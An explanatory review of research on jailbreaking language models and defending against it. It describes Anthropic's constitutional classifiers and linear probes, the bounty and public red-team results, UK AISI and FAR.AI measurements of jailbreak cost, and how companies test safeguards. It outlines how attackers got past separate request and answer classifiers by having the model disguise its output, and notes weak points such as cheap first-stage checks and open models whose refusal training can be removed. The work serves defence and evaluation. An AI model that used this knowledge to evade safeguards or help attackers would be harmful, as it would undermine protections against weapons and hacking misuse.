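The problem is harder to define partly because jailbreaks have no size limit and no correct label. It also isn't clear what counts as an attack. If a user types out a forbidden text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness, and there is no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Attackers may also have more power. An attacker who downloads an open model can retrain it or remove parts of it without caring whether its other abilities suffer. Nobody studied image attackers with this power, since they could have just ruined the classifier.

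The problem is harder to solve for text because the best image defences are difficult to apply. No text attack is as reliable as projected gradient descent, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know, and they cannot certify that a model is robust without a bound on the attacker's changes. Some researchers hope to block harmful answers by monitoring a model's internal activity for particular patterns, but *Position* points out that similar detectors for adversarial images failed.

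Evaluation is harder partly because companies update closed models without announcing it. Two research groups may therefore test different systems under the same name, and a third can't repeat either test. Evaluators must also check that a defended model remains useful, because a model could resist every attack by refusing every request. No single test covers everything people do with a language model, whereas accuracy on a test set was enough to measure an image classifier's usefulness.

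Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that the problems only look harder because researchers now work on real security. They accept that showing a real danger is valuable even when nobody can define it precisely, but argue that a field that can't solve narrow problems with clear rules has little hope of solving the broader ones.

Another objection is that companies may not need a perfect defence if several imperfect layers make failures rare. The paper agrees that layers have protected users, but warns that outsiders cannot properly test complicated, secret systems. A further objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. The paper replies that they fail less often on average, but that most still produce harmful answers under a determined attack.

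That reply is correct about the worst case. But evaluators can also track how much work a successful attack takes, a measure between the average case and the worst case. The best evidence of progress uses this measure, and some of it comes from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, narrowed the problem to universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. Someone without scientific training would need help with many steps of making a weapon and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

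The researchers trained separate classifiers to guard Anthropic's Claude models:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of both kinds.
3. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised some as known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate new attacks.
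4. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding many ordinary requests to reduce false alarms.

The answer classifier calculates a new score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new training data.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One participant seemed to succeed, but had benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

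The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives results for an improved version. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The share of users' ordinary requests that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

After that static evaluation, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

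The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

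### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past classifiers that checked requests and answers separately, by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used an "exchange classifier", which examines the answer together with the request.

This worked better but cost more, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. The final version uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token, whereas running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the exchange classifier and combines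 the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe was difficult because each example conversation had only one label, harmful or harmless. Many harmful conversations begin innocently, so a probe trained to predict the final label at every token would score innocent openings too high. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in the training loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's current score at that token and τ is a constant they set to 1. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful conversation therefore adds little to the loss, but a high score in a harmless conversation adds a lot. During training, they also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to block an answer.

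They paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system. A "high-risk" weakness is an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
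| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a small first-stage model | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Exchange classifier with a linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The added computing has fallen sharply, to about 1% for the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the figure published in 2025. In the table, the earlier design's refusal rate is only 0.073%, so the improvement over that design is much smaller.

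The gain in robustness is less certain. The final system may well be the strongest, but the counts are too low to establish it. At the earlier design's rate of 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000. If weaknesses turned up at random, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the version with a small first-stage model, they would expect to find 1.7, and would find one or none nearly half the time.

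Results also depend on who does the testing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Testers in the paid programme also found none for the version with a small first-stage model, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

A first check that uses little compute can also weaken a system, because the stronger classifier never examines requests that the first check lets through. Bayoumi and colleagues found this in an early version of their defence, which added protection only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe reduces this risk by sending about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, roughly a hundred times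 as much as the system ultimately refuses.

Complicated jailbreaks may give attackers worse answers, but this is not a dependable protection. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But according to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, a 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and colleagues found that sophisticated jailbreaks barely reduced the abilities of leading models.

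### From minutes to hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards for several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

But the work required to find a jailbreak had increased sharply. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

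The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated on biology, where the danger is great and relatively few harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Open models remained very hard to protect, because users can cheaply undo refusal training and switch off any classifier, and developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

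More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, differences in scientific ability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands a disguised request but a weaker model monitoring it doesn't. UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

### Raising the price and ruling out an attack

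A certificate for an image guarantees that no change within a given radius will alter the model's classification, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of. No test of a language model's safeguards gives such a guarantee. If testers needed seven hours to get past the safeguards, an attacker may be willing to spend that long or may find a faster method.

Layers can make a successful attack much more expensive. Suppose a model, a request classifier and an answer classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. At ten cents per attempt, finding one would cost about $100 on average. But if an attack that gets past one layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, one in 40 succeeds, and the cost falls to $4. Layers are therefore most useful when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues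 found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

FAR.AI has tried to measure directly how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. It combined mostly public jailbreak techniques into about 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models in July 2026. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model with the same tools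 would probably cost more than $14,000.

Every model faced the same attacks, so these figures are good evidence that some companies protect their models far better than others. They are weaker evidence of how much a skilled attacker would spend. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, and it didn't let the attacker adjust an attack after a refusal. For some models, letting an expert choose which techniques to combine produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

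The cost of breaking the cheapest model to attack also matters more than the average cost, because someone who fails with one model can try another. Safeguards that cost $14,000 to break achieve little if a comparable model gives the same help for $58. Strong safeguards are most valuable when only a few well-protected models have a dangerous ability. UK AISI argues that they can then allow time for other precautions before models that are cheaper to break gain the same ability.

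Fixed limits on a system come closer to a guarantee, as long as the software that enforces them is secure. But each limit protects only against particular actions, and an agent that can do almost nothing is of little use. Companies also set limits for people. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic intends to block some legitimate but dangerous security work on Claude Fable 5 until it can better confirm who is doing it.

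### How companies test safeguards now

Developers test safeguards with public contests, hired experts and automated attackers, often on the same model. Any of these methods can prove that a weakness exists, but as with image classifiers, failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Contests attract people with unusual ideas. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the most successful participant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first competition, in September 2024, contestants often broke the safeguards of Chinese models within minutes. The safeguards of the best-protected models took many hours to break, but usually no more than about a day. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt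 injection against agents.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have become substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people can attack agents because doing so requires more technical skill. A fall in successful attacks in a contest could therefore mean that the models have improved, that fewer skilled people took part, or both.

Hired experts can get access that the public can't. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could examine others separately, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one behind it. This level of access is close to that in white-box testing of image classifiers. But experts are scarce, and an hour of one team's work is hard to compare with an hour of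 another's when one team is more skilled or knows more.

Automated attackers can easily repeat the same test on every new model. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra and ran new automated attacks against it. On the company's tests for forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retesting old jailbreaks shows whether earlier repairs still work, but neither these retests nor a refusal rate can measure how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak.

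Hacking requests are difficult to screen because defenders and criminals ask for much of the same help. Anthropic therefore gives Claude Fable 5's classifiers a "safety margin", meaning they block a large share of low-risk requests, including some harmless ones, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The margin is wider than on earlier models, which makes the system less useful to honest security workers.

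Fable 5's safeguards did not prevent every jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026, days after its release, because of a jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after dealing with the problem. About two weeks later, FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These findings are compatible because FAR.AI used a fixed toolkit and the earlier jailbreak was no longer available.

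After this episode, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would get a high rating for what it adds if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but the same discovery today would score zero because every standard scanner detects the flaw.
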